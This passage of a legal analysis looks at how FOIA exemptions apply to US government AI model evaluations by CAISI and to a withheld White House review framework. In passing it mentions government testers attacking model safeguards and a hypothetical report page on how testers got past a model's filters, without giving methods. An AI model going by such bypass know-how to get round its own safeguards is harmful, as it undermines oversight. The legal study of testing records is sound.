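Flyers Rights then proposed a compromise drawn from two trial-court rulings. The exemption would apply if officials repeated, slightly modified or summarised what a company told them, but not if they analysed or substantially reformulated it. The judges rejected this because nothing in the statute supports it. The test is whether release would reveal the company's information, however much officials have reworked it. Tatel added that an agency can sometimes release its analysis without revealing the company's information, and that it must adequately explain why it can't release something it wrote.

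The FAA had released two of the four documents with parts blacked out and withheld the other two entirely. Tatel wrote that an agency will often be able to release at least part of such comments, but he accepted the FAA's explanation that these two would reveal technical data and Boeing's methods of showing that it complied with the rules. Boeing had explained that even a table of contents could give competitors a "roadmap" to its methods. Courts presume that an agency has released whatever it can separate from the exempt material, and Flyers Rights offered no evidence to overcome that presumption.

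Another argument in the case could come up again with AI. Flyers Rights accepted that Boeing customarily kept the documents private, but argued that Boeing could not expect confidentiality after so many public promises of openness. Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen on this subject". The judges found that neither his statements nor the FAA's amounted to an explicit promise to release these documents. A developer's general pledge to be transparent would therefore do little to weaken its claim to confidentiality, though it would lose that claim for any result it printed in a system card.

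The group also argued that Boeing's methods of showing compliance had become part of the FAA's law, which an agency may not keep secret. The judges replied that no court had used the rule against secret law to limit Exemption 4, and also that the methods bound no one but Boeing. A requester might do better with this argument if officials required every developer's models to pass a test that one developer had devised.

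### How AI testing differs from the 737 MAX review

In *Flyers Rights*, the FAA's staff were commenting on material from Boeing. CAISI's testers run a model and record what it does, so a finding may not draw on any company document. To rely on the decision, CAISI would have to identify the developer's information that the finding would reveal. It could probably do so for a passage explaining how testers got past a filter whose design the developer had described to them. This would be much harder for a sentence reporting that the model solved more tasks than its predecessor.

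Boeing's methods could also stay secret after the plane returned to service. By contrast, once a developer releases a model, outsiders can run many of the same tests, so a score reveals less private information. But CAISI's agreements let it ignore terms of service that would stop an ordinary customer from attacking a model's safeguards, so others may be unable to reproduce some of its results lawfully.

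Finally, Boeing needed the FAA's approval to put the plane back in the air, while AI developers volunteer for testing. Since *Argus Leader*, this difference no longer changes the meaning of "confidential". But it could help an agency satisfy the foreseeable-harm rule, because a developer that dislikes a release can stop cooperating. *Flyers Rights* does not discuss that rule.

Other agencies may also have copies of a report that CAISI holds. CAISI chairs a task force on national-security testing that includes the National Security Agency and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and one of the task force's goals is to distribute findings to security officials. A requester can ask those agencies for the same report, though they can invoke more security exemptions.

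### Joint reports, e-mails and meeting notes

If CAISI and a developer write a report together, the exemption again depends on whether the information was "obtained from a person", but officials have to apply that test to each passage because joint authorship does not make the government's work the company's. They have a strong case for withholding the developer's account of its training data and a weak one for withholding CAISI's account of its own experiment. If a paragraph combines findings from both, *Flyers Rights* allows the agency to withhold whatever would reveal the developer's contribution.

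The co-author may be someone other than the developer. CAISI also works with the UK's AI Security Institute and with METR, a nonprofit that tests models. Both count as persons, since neither is a US federal agency. The dispute would then be over whether the information is "commercial", because neither sells the model it tested. An agency could still argue that it is, because the findings describe the developer's product.

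Whether Exemption 4 covers an e-mail or a set of meeting notes depends on the content. An e-mail in which the developer sends its test results should be treated like the report itself. An e-mail arranging a call is hardly commercial, and the agency should release it. In an official's notes of that call, what the developer said can qualify as information obtained from a person, but the official's own impressions cannot. The agency may be able to withhold those impressions under Exemption 5.

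The Exemption 4 claim is weakest for messages that officials send to companies, such as the 28 that ONCD refused to give Protect Democracy. These messages identify trusted partners, and a developer may have supplied some of the names, since developers help choose the partners. But if officials picked a partner themselves, they did not obtain that name from anyone, even if they sent it to a company in confidence.

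### The testing agreements

Courts may find it hardest to say who supplied the information in a testing agreement, because both sides negotiated it. The "obtained from a person" and "commercial" requirements both matter here, and the agency's case for withholding the main terms is fairly weak. The Justice Department's doubts about keeping government prices confidential should apply equally to what the government promised a developer in return for access. An annex with launch dates or technical details of an unreleased model would be easier to withhold.

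NIST has already made some of the terms public. In a presentation on March 27, 2026, NIST (2026) listed memorandums of understanding with three leading AI developers, the UK institute and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. It described three main terms:

- privileged access to models before and after release;
- confidential sharing of evaluation results, to improve safeguards and testing methods; and
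- a waiver of terms of service, so that testers can attack a model's safeguards and look for security problems.

The promise of confidential sharing helps a developer that submits its own results, because it is the kind of assurance the Supreme Court mentioned in *Argus Leader*. It helps much less with results that CAISI produces and sends to the developer, because an agency cannot meet the "obtained from a person" requirement by promising to keep its own work confidential.

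Reuters found that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, less than a week after making it. Removing the page does not make the existence of the agreements confidential again, because the press had already reported the companies' names and the purpose of the testing.

### Extra protection for cooperative research

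Federal law also lets agencies protect research done with a private partner under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. A federal laboratory such as NIST can sign a CRADA, under which each side contributes resources such as staff, equipment or data. The secrecy provisions are in 15 U.S.C. § 3710a(c)(7).

Under subparagraph (A), the laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtained from the partner through the research. This prohibition covers the same information as Exemption 4 and has no time limit, but it removes the agency's discretion to release the information. It should also satisfy the foreseeable-harm rule.

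Subparagraph (B) also covers information that the research itself produces, including results from government staff. If a result would have been a trade secret or confidential commercial information had it come from the partner, the laboratory's director may protect it for up to five years after its development, including by exempting it from FOIA. The director can therefore protect results that Exemption 4 doesn't cover because they were not "obtained from a person". An agency could keep a test result from June 2026 secret until June 2031, when few people would still be using the model.

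This protection applies only if the director chooses to grant it and the result is still commercial and private. If the partner publishes a score, neither subparagraph protects it.

CAISI probably cannot use these rules for its main tests of leading developers' models. In the March presentation, NIST listed its agreements with those developers as memorandums of understanding, separately from its CRADAs. The CRADA partners include METR, the data company Scale AI, the research organisation RAND and Carnegie Mellon University. More than 290 organisations take part in NIST's AI Consortium through a CRADA. CRADA partners give CAISI access to private benchmarks and proprietary data.

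A developer could still argue that its memorandum is a CRADA in substance, because the statute defines these agreements by what each side contributes, whatever their title. A judge would need to read the full text to decide. Requesters therefore have a reason to ask for the agreement along with the test results, since it may determine whether the five-year protection is available.

Joint work under a research agreement can also end in publication. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was the company's first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Officials can't treat the published contents of such a benchmark as confidential when those contents appear in another report.

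### What NIST has released on request

Two requests from 2024, both filed through the records site MuckRock, give a limited picture of how NIST responds. In *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, Feathers (2024) asked for agendas and minutes from the steering committee and working groups of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that worked with CAISI's predecessor. NIST released some documents with an interim response and later sent a further letter. MuckRock lists the request as completed.

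The other request, *AI disclosures* (Holmes, 2024), came closer to developers' own information. It sought what companies had told the Commerce Department under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required reports on models and computing clusters above certain sizes. Holmes named Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. NIST replied with an attachment and a covering e-mail that does not mention an exemption or state whether NIST had any such reports, so the exchange is poor evidence of how the agency would treat a developer's test results.

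### The order to stop publishing

For a time, people could read CAISI's assessments without filing a request. In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the unit to stop publishing them while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, according to unnamed people cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the Hindustan Times' reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* article. They also said that White House officials had ordered the removal of the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept testing models internally.

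On June 26, Senator Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish its research where possible. His letter cited two published evaluations, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

CAISI did publish another assessment three weeks later, on July 17. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The testers found that the model's safeguards let it help develop cyber exploits and that it was probably the most capable model of its kind when it came out. In late November, this was still the only assessment under the news heading on CAISI's page at NIST.

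Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. On November 8, the Associated Press reported that the unit had stopped publishing its research. It also reported, citing two former officials, that the unit's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The statement about research is too broad if it includes guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the unit had helped write for handling incidents during AI training and testing. On November 24, the unit also asked for public comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. The evidence fits a narrower halt, affecting mainly reports on American developers' models.

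Anyone can still request an unpublished assessment under FOIA, because an instruction not to publish is not an exemption. The halt could help developers over time, since publishing nothing about American models for a long time might start to look like an implied assurance of confidentiality, but that assurance would protect only the information developers supplied.

Requesters can use CAISI's GLM-5.2 report as a comparison. CAISI could test that model without any confidential help from its maker, so Exemption 4 would have offered little reason to withhold the findings. CAISI also published comparisons with American models, rating GLM-5.2's overall capabilities as similar to GPT-5.2's and its cyber capabilities as similar to Opus 4.6's. Because the agency has published its own measurements of released American models, it would find it awkward to argue that every such measurement is the developer's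 confidential information.

### A hypothetical ten-page report

In a hypothetical case, CAISI tests an unreleased model in June under a memorandum of understanding and writes a ten-page report. In August, the developer releases the model with a system card that includes the developer's own overall score on a hacking test. A reporter requests CAISI's report in September. The report is final and unclassified, the developer has no CRADA, and officials consider only Exemption 4 and the law on cooperative research.

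| Page | Contents | Likely decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Title, date and name of the model | Release | CAISI wrote the title, and the developer has announced the model |
| 2 | CAISI's main findings, with one unpublished figure from the developer | Release all but the figure | The findings are CAISI's own; the figure came from the developer in confidence |
| 3 | Dates of access and a technical description of the test version | Release the dates; withhold the description | Only the description reveals private details from the developer |
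| 4 | The developer's account of how it trained the model | Withhold | Confidential commercial information, and perhaps a trade secret |
| 5 | CAISI's methods and tasks, plus ten tasks that a testing company lent under a CRADA | Release the methods and CAISI's tasks; withhold the ten | The law on cooperative research forbids disclosure of the company's confidential tasks |
| 6 | CAISI's score on each task | Release | CAISI produced the scores |
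| 7 | The developer's scores beside CAISI's | Release CAISI's scores and the developer's overall score; withhold the developer's other scores | The system card already gives the overall score |
| 8 | How testers got past the model's filters | Release the number of successful attempts; withhold details of the filters | The details would reveal the design that the developer described to CAISI |
| 9 | CAISI's recommendations and the developer's reply | Release recommendations that make sense on their own; withhold private details in the reply | The developer supplied the reply, but CAISI wrote the recommendations |
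| 10 | Conclusions and a list of published sources | Release | CAISI reached the conclusions, and the sources are public |

Pages 6 and 8 would probably cause the most argument. The developer might say that rivals could use the task-by-task scores on page 6 to learn where its model is weak. That could be a commercial harm, but harm matters only after the agency has shown that the information came from the developer. CAISI might want to withhold its own attack instructions on page 8 because they are dangerous. Because CAISI invented those instructions, Exemption 4 is a poor fit and officials would have to use another exemption, unless the instructions reveal how the filters work.

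CAISI could also claim that the developer's information appears throughout the report, as the FAA did for two of its documents. CAISI would then need a declaration explaining why even the conclusions reveal private information, which would be hard to do for pages 1, 6 and 10 in this example.

Several of these decisions could have been different if the reporter had asked in July. The developer might not yet have announced the model then, and CAISI would have had a good reason to withhold the model's name and the access dates. It could also have withheld the developer's overall score on page 7, which the developer had not yet published in the system card. CAISI would still have had to consider releasing its own scores with the model's name blacked out, unless a reader could identify the model from those scores.

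## How federal agencies withhold AI records on security and internal-deliberation grounds

Exemption 4 gives CAISI little basis for withholding attack instructions that its own testers write, however dangerous they are. Officials would have to use other exemptions, mainly 1 (classified records), 3 (records another statute protects) and 5 (internal communications). The White House cited all three, along with Exemption 4, when it refused Protect Democracy's request for records on the White House review of AI models.

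### Exemption 1: properly classified records

An agency can use Exemption 1 only if officials have properly classified the record under an executive order on national security. The order that governs this is Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in December 2009. In a case brought by a privacy group, the D.C. Circuit (2025) described two requirements: the information must meet the order's substantive criteria, and officials must have classified it as the order prescribes. The order sets four conditions:

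1. An official with the authority to classify information has done so.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
3. The information falls within one of the categories in the order.
4. The official has determined that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

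Tests of a model's cyber capabilities could fit several classification categories, such as intelligence methods, technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. Tests of whether a model helps people make chemical weapons could fit the category for weapons of mass destruction. But Exemption 1 covers only records that officials have actually classified, and NIST describes CAISI's evaluations as unclassified, so the exemption does not currently cover them.

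Officials can classify a record even after someone has requested it. Executive Order 13526 allows this if the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official takes part in or directs the decision, document by document. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy had used Exemption 2, on internal personnel rules, to withhold maps and data about explosives stored at a base in Washington State. The Supreme Court held that Exemption 2 did not cover them, but noted that the government could generally classify sensitive material after a request arrived. Classification may be CAISI's only dependable way to withhold attack instructions that it wrote itself.

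Judges can decide for themselves whether officials classified a record properly, but in practice they defer heavily to the agency. Congress gave them this power in 1974, after the Supreme Court had held that they could not review whether a classification was justified. The D.C. Circuit gives substantial weight to a detailed declaration from the agency, and accepts a prediction of harm if it is logical or plausible. A requester's best arguments are that the declaration is vague, that other evidence contradicts it, or that the government has already officially disclosed the same information. A leak to the press does not count as official disclosure.

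An agency can sometimes refuse even to confirm that it has a record. In *Schaerr v. Department of Justice* (2023), the D.C. Circuit allowed several intelligence agencies to respond this way to a request about surveillance. The National Security Agency could respond the same way to a request for its tests of a particular AI model if the existence of those tests were classified.

### Exemption 3: records another statute protects

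Exemption 3 requires a statute that leaves officials no discretion to release the information, sets particular criteria for withholding it, or names the types of information to withhold. A statute passed after late October 2009 must also cite Exemption 3. The agency must then show that the record falls within the statute, which the Agriculture Department failed to do in the food-stamp case.

The foreseeable-harm rule does not apply to Exemption 3, so an agency with a suitable statute need not explain what harm release would cause. Judges interpret the statute themselves but defer more to agencies on facts about intelligence, so a security statute may protect records much as classification does. In a September 2025 ruling summarized by the Justice Department (2025), a trial judge considered a letter from two senators that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had withheld in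 part under both Exemption 3 and the exemption for classified records. The judge wrote that the two exemptions call for different analyses, but that the only question in this dispute was whether release would improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The White House cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for its AI records. The act encourages companies to share information about computer threats with each other and with the government, and it protects cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a software vulnerability or a method of exploiting one. A defensive measure is a procedure, technique or device that detects, prevents or reduces a threat to an information system.

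If a company shares either with a federal agency under the Act, the agency must withhold it "without discretion". The Act cites Exemption 3, as required for a statute of its date. It also protects companies from some lawsuits over what they share, and they keep their trade-secret rights after sharing.

If a developer's unreleased model finds a serious flaw in a widely used operating system and the developer reports it to the government under the Act, the agency must withhold the description of the flaw because it is a cyber threat indicator. The model's score on a hacking test is much harder to fit into that definition, since it describes the model's capability rather than a particular threat. The protection doesn't cover a flaw that CAISI's own staff discover, because no one shared it with the government.

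Congress originally set the Act to expire on September 30, 2025, and it then lapsed for about six weeks, according to Protect Democracy's complaint. Lawmakers have since extended it three times. The complaint mentions only one lapse, but Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two. The second was probably a gap of a few days between extensions around the beginning of February 2026.

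The next extension ran to September 30, 2026. Congress then extended the Act to December 11 through a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The president signed the bill on September 2, according to Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026).

In late November 2026, the Act was in force but due to expire on December 11. The House had passed a defense bill that would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations urged congressional leaders on November 1 to keep that provision. But the Senate had not begun debating its own version after a vote to start debate failed in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

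Another stopgap funding bill may come first. *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a November 24 analysis by the law firm Akin, describes support among senior Democrats for a short extension into January. Such a bill would not automatically renew the Act, and the House's version of the last stopgap did not include a renewal.

If the Act lapses on December 11, it will still protect information that companies shared while it was in force, so a requester could not use the lapse to obtain a vulnerability report from July. A company that sent a similar report on December 12 would not have that guarantee, and the agency would need another ground to withhold it, most likely Exemption 4.

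### Export-control, defense-production and critical-infrastructure laws

Three other statutes could protect some AI records, but each depends on how the government obtained the information.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to withhold information submitted or obtained in connection with export licences, reporting requirements, enforcement and other operations under the Act, unless the Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. This could matter for records from June 2026, when the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), citing its export-control authority, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models. If Anthropic sent BIS test results in response, the bureau would have a good argument for withholding them. Giving the same results to CAISI for voluntary testing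 would not by itself protect them under the Act.

The Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to provide information about the industrial base. The government may not disclose information that a company asks it to keep confidential, or that the President considers confidential, unless the President decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. President Biden relied on the Act to require reports from developers in his 2023 order. An agency cannot use the Act to withhold a report that a developer volunteered outside that process.

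The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security about the security of systems such as power grids. The submitter must include an express statement asking for protection. A developer might use the Act to protect a report that its model could disable equipment at a water plant. The Act would not protect the report if the developer sent it only to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department.

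### Exemption 5: deliberation, legal advice and presidential communications

Exemption 5 covers memorandums and letters within or between agencies that the government could refuse to hand over in a civil lawsuit. An agency must therefore show both that the record is internal and that a legal privilege protects it. Three privileges matter most for AI policy:

| Privilege | What the agency must show | Example |
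|---|---|---|
| Deliberative process | Officials wrote the record before a decision, as part of making it | A memo advising whether to ask a developer to delay a model |
| Attorney-client | The record is a confidential communication between a lawyer and client about legal advice | A lawyer's view of whether the government can require testing |
| Presidential communications | The President or close advisers sought or received the record while making a presidential decision | Advice to the President on a draft executive order |

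The deliberative-process privilege protects opinions and recommendations much better than facts. CAISI could probably withhold a tester's suggestion that the government should oppose a model's release, but it should usually release the scores the tester cited. It could withhold the scores in a draft if their selection would reveal how officials were weighing the decision.

A draft can keep its protection even if no final version appears. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court considered draft opinions concluding that a proposed rule on power-plant cooling water would harm protected species. The Environmental Protection Agency changed the rule, and the drafts were never completed. The justices held that the drafts remained privileged because the agencies that wrote them had not treated them as their final view. A court might treat a draft CAISI evaluation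 the same way if the developer fixed its model after reading the draft and CAISI then dropped the evaluation.

The presidential-communications privilege is broader than the deliberative-process privilege. It can cover a whole document, including the facts in it, and even a document written after the decision. But courts limit it to the President and close White House advisers, so an agency cannot invoke it just because its work began with an executive order.

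Courts usually defer less to agencies under Exemption 5 than on national security, because judges regularly decide disputes about drafts and legal advice. The foreseeable-harm rule also applies. For deliberative records, the D.C. Circuit held in 2021 that an agency must give a "focused and concrete demonstration" of how release would impede its deliberations. Asserting that officials would speak less frankly is not enough.

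### The request for the White House's review rules

*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, No. 26-3064, is about the voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 called for. On August 3, 2026, a White House official told reporters that officials had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration went over the finished framework with companies the next day but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

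Protect Democracy sent its requests to ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, BIS and the Treasury on August 7. The six-part *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covered the framework's complete text, records of the companies involved, and the legal authority behind it. It also covered the terms of participation, the companies involved and the legal authority for GOLD EAGLE, the vulnerability clearinghouse.

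According to the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), ONCD wrote on August 17 that it would respond "in more than 20 days due to limited resources". The group treated this as a refusal to expedite its request and appealed the next day. No other agency had addressed the substance of its request by the time the group sued on September 1.

In its court papers, Protect Democracy said it was not seeking classified information. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or for the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed to support its motion for an injunction, argued that the framework existed in final form and appeared to be unclassified, since an official had apparently acknowledged this and the government had shared it with private companies.

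The two sides then negotiated. In a joint status report on September 15, the group narrowed its request to four categories, as Bot Mutiny describes them:

- the framework's text;
- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE;
- the documents identifying trusted partners; and
- records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

The narrower request dropped the search for every company that the government had invited or considered. The Information said the later refusal came despite a September agreement between the parties. An agreement to search for and process certain records does not necessarily include a promise to release them.

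ONCD issued its refusal letter and Vaughn index on October 30, and Protect Democracy posted them on its website. *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) gives the same totals as Bot Mutiny.

| Type of record | Dates in 2026 | Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 1 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
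| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| E-mails to AI labs, and one Commerce Department letter, identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 28 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |
| Total | | 30 | 60 | |

These records concern how the government runs its review and who gets early access to models, not how any model performed in a test, so none of them is an AI safety assessment. A ruling on them could show how far judges will accept the government's security claims about AI, but it would not decide whether CAISI can withhold test results.

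As of late November, no court appears to have ruled on the exemptions. The government has given only short reasons for them, which it would normally have to defend in sworn declarations. Those declarations could fill some of the gaps below.

### Can Exemption 1 cover an unclassified framework?

Exemption 1 does not apply if the framework is unclassified. Protect Democracy's main evidence that it is unclassified is a remark by the unnamed White House official. Asked about the framework's secrecy, the official told Axios that officials would not "broadcast" things to everyone "just because things are unclassified". This most naturally means that the framework was unclassified on August 3. Executive Order 14409 also suggests this, since it calls for a classified benchmarking process but does not describe the framework as classified.

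Neither point is conclusive. The official spoke of "things" in general and may not have known how each page was marked. Even if the order did not classify the framework, officials could have done so under Executive Order 13526. They could also have classified it after the request arrived, though the government would then have to show that a sufficiently senior official took part. ONCD should be able to say who classified the document and when.

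The government also has plausible security reasons for withholding records. The framework may refer to the classified threshold for covered models. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the order but explains that officials would want a classified benchmark because adversaries could otherwise work out which exploits the government can detect. The White House has argued that national-security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A commentator in Semafor's *View* suggested that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

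Hickok overstates the restriction, however, in writing that people cannot use records requests to obtain the benchmark's criteria or results. Executive Order 14409 cannot repeal FOIA, so anyone can still request the results, and the government must justify each refusal. It would probably succeed in withholding properly classified results.

These reasons support secrecy for the benchmark better than for the procedures around it. A rule about how long the government may keep a model would not obviously help a hostile hacker. ONCD wrote that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". Executive Order 13526 uses "damage" for Confidential information, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret, so ONCD's phrase does not exactly match any level. The wording may be a slip, but a judge would want to know which level officials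 chose and what damage they expected.

Company employees can receive classified information, but they normally need a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know it. If officials gave the framework to people without clearances, that would be good evidence that it was unclassified at the time, but sharing it only with people who had clearances would prove very little.

The Exemption 1 claim is more surprising for the 28 messages, because officials cannot send classified information over ordinary e-mail. They may have used a secure system. They may also have classified the names as a group, since the order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts that together reveal something needing protection. A complete list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking model could show foreign spies where to look for it. That concern is serious,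 but it better justifies withholding the partners' names than withholding every word of the messages.

### Does the 2015 cybersecurity law cover these records?

The government's Exemption 3 claim looks weak based on what it has said so far. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects threat indicators and defensive measures shared with the government. But the framework is a government document about reviewing AI models, and the names of trusted partners describe neither a threat nor a way of stopping one.

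The government has a better argument for withholding parts of the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework would require high-security storage for models, detailed logs of who uses them, and limits on employees' access during the review. Such precautions could count as defensive measures. If Anthropic, OpenAI or Google described its own precautions when commenting on the draft, and officials copied them into the text, the Act might protect those passages, provided the company had shared them under the Act. It would not protect rules that officials devised themselves.

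In the Act, Congress protected two defined kinds of information, not everything a company sends for a cybersecurity purpose. To withhold the partner lists under the Act, officials would therefore need to show more than that the labs shared customer names as part of a wider effort to find and fix vulnerabilities. The Act's expiry date does not help Protect Democracy, since all the records for which ONCD cited the Act date from when it was in force.

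### Does showing the framework to companies defeat Exemption 5?

The answer depends on what the companies received and which privilege the government invokes. ONCD cited all three privileges described above. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that companies at the White House meeting agreed to the proposed arrangement, but officials could have explained the framework on slides without handing over the seven-page text. A judge would need to know whether any company received that document or only heard about its contents.

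If a company did receive the framework, the attorney-client claim would be hard to sustain, because a client who shows legal advice to outsiders normally gives up the privilege. Disclosure has a narrower effect on the deliberative and presidential privileges. In *In re Sealed Case* (1997), a dispute over White House papers about a former agriculture secretary, the D.C. Circuit held that giving a document to outsiders waives these privileges for that document, but not for related papers. The government could therefore still withhold its internal debates over what the framework should contain.

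The deliberative-process claim has another problem that does not depend on disclosure. The privilege protects advice that comes before a decision, and the White House had announced that the framework was complete. Agencies generally cannot use Exemption 5 to withhold rules they are applying. The government could reply that it was still discussing next steps with companies, and that a voluntary framework binds no one. That reply would be more convincing if officials had kept revising the text, and much less convincing if they have been using the July 31 version to run reviews.

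The presidential-communications privilege avoids this problem because it can cover a final document. In *America First Legal Foundation v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (D.D.C. 2023), the Departments of the Treasury, Veterans Affairs, and Housing and Urban Development had used Exemption 5 to withhold in full the completed strategic plans they sent to the White House under an executive order. Those plans went to the President's staff, whereas officials wrote the AI framework for use with companies.

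*Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013) is a closer precedent. The government had refused to release President Obama's directive on global development, which officials had circulated widely. Judge Huvelle rejected the claim of presidential privilege and ordered the government to release the directive. She distinguished confidential advice to a President from final instructions that officials use to govern. Protect Democracy can make the same argument about the framework, although the government may answer that it shared the text narrowly and under nondisclosure terms. Another trial judge would not have to follow her decision.

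The government has a stronger case for withholding the draft executive order. The draft dates from May 24, nine days before the President signed the final version, and includes ONCD's discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. No one has reported that officials showed this draft to companies. Publishing the final order in June did not waive protection for earlier versions, and comparing them with the final text could reveal what lawyers or presidential advisers changed.

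The draft gives Protect Democracy a second reason to question the search, besides the missing GOLD EAGLE terms. The government offered the draft as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, but officials wrote it before either existed. There may be later legal memos, which could well be privileged too. If there are none, that would interest Protect Democracy, which doubts whether the government has statutory authority for the review.

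### Are government e-mails naming trusted partners "obtained from a person"?

Lists of trusted partners can be withheld as confidential commercial information even though officials wrote them. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) says it derived the partners from confidential customer lists that the labs had submitted for national security purposes. Under *Flyers Rights*, a company's information keeps its protection when officials repeat it in their own documents. Customer lists are a standard example of commercial information, and a lab could reasonably worry that rivals would use the names to win its customers. ONCD's claim is therefore considerably stronger than it would be if officials had drawn up the lists themselves.

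But an official's decision to approve a customer originates with the government, even though the lab supplied the customer's name. The government can answer that disclosing the approval would reveal the name. That is probably right for an individual partner, but it would not justify withholding the number of partners or the criteria for choosing them, unless those details would reveal something about a lab's customers.

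The Exemption 4 claim also fails for any name that officials added. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25, the date of the earliest message, that ONCD and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. The claim would have support if officials only approved names from OpenAI's list, but not if they proposed a bank or a foreign government that was not a customer. The word "derived" does not rule out such additions, so Protect Democracy could ask ONCD to confirm that every name came from a lab.

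Some partners may also have announced their early access. Their names would then no longer be confidential, but ONCD could still try to withhold them under Exemption 1 if no official had confirmed them.

### Could the government release any part?

ONCD may find it hardest to defend its claim that it could not separate a single passage from 60 pages. Some critics of the secrecy ask for less than full release. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the President to publish the framework but accepted that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

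Executive Order 13526 generally requires officials to mark which portions of a classified document are classified, so the framework's own markings may show which parts Exemption 1 covers. If a paragraph on nondisclosure terms is marked unclassified, Exemption 1 does not protect it, and the government would need Exemption 3 or 5 to withhold it. In the messages to labs, officials could black out the partners' names and consider releasing the dates, the senders and any standard wording about the conditions of access. If a message contains little except names, the redacted version may not be useful.

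Courts presume that an agency has released whatever it reasonably can, so Protect Democracy will need to give the judge a reason to doubt it. The official's remark and the sharing with companies may be enough to raise that doubt about the framework. The judge could then read the seven pages in private, which would take less time than another round of declarations.

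## How companies are warned of a release and sue to stop it

The government withheld every page of ONCD's 30 records, so the AI companies whose customer lists ONCD used have had no reason to sue. When officials decide to release a company's information, federal rules require them to warn the company and give it a few days to object. If the objection fails, the company can file a reverse-FOIA suit asking a federal judge to block the release.

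### The warning and the objection

The warning system dates from June 23, 1987, when President Reagan signed Executive Order 12600 (Reagan Library, 1987). When someone requests a company's confidential commercial information and the agency determines that it may have to release it, the agency must tell the company and consider its objections. If the agency overrules the objections, it must explain why in writing a reasonable time before the release. Companies cannot enforce the order in court, so a company that never got its notice would do better to rely on the agency's own regulation.

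The order also defines confidential information by the risk of "substantial competitive harm", the test the Supreme Court rejected in 2019. The Commerce Department's rule, 15 C.F.R. § 4.9, which applies to CAISI, instead covers any commercial or financial information from a submitter that Exemption 4 may protect, according to eCFR's *Confidential commercial information*.

When a developer sends a report to CAISI, or within a reasonable time afterward, it should mark the portions it considers confidential. The marking lasts ten years unless the developer justifies a longer period. If the developer marked material in good faith, the department must generally warn it before releasing that material, though the marking does not make the material exempt. For unmarked material, the department must give notice only if it has reason to believe that Exemption 4 may apply.

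The rule defines a submitter as anyone outside the federal government from whom the department obtains the information "directly or indirectly", including a foreign government. A developer should therefore get notice even if its data reached CAISI through a testing contractor. The UK's AI Security Institute should also get notice about commercial information it contributed to a joint report.

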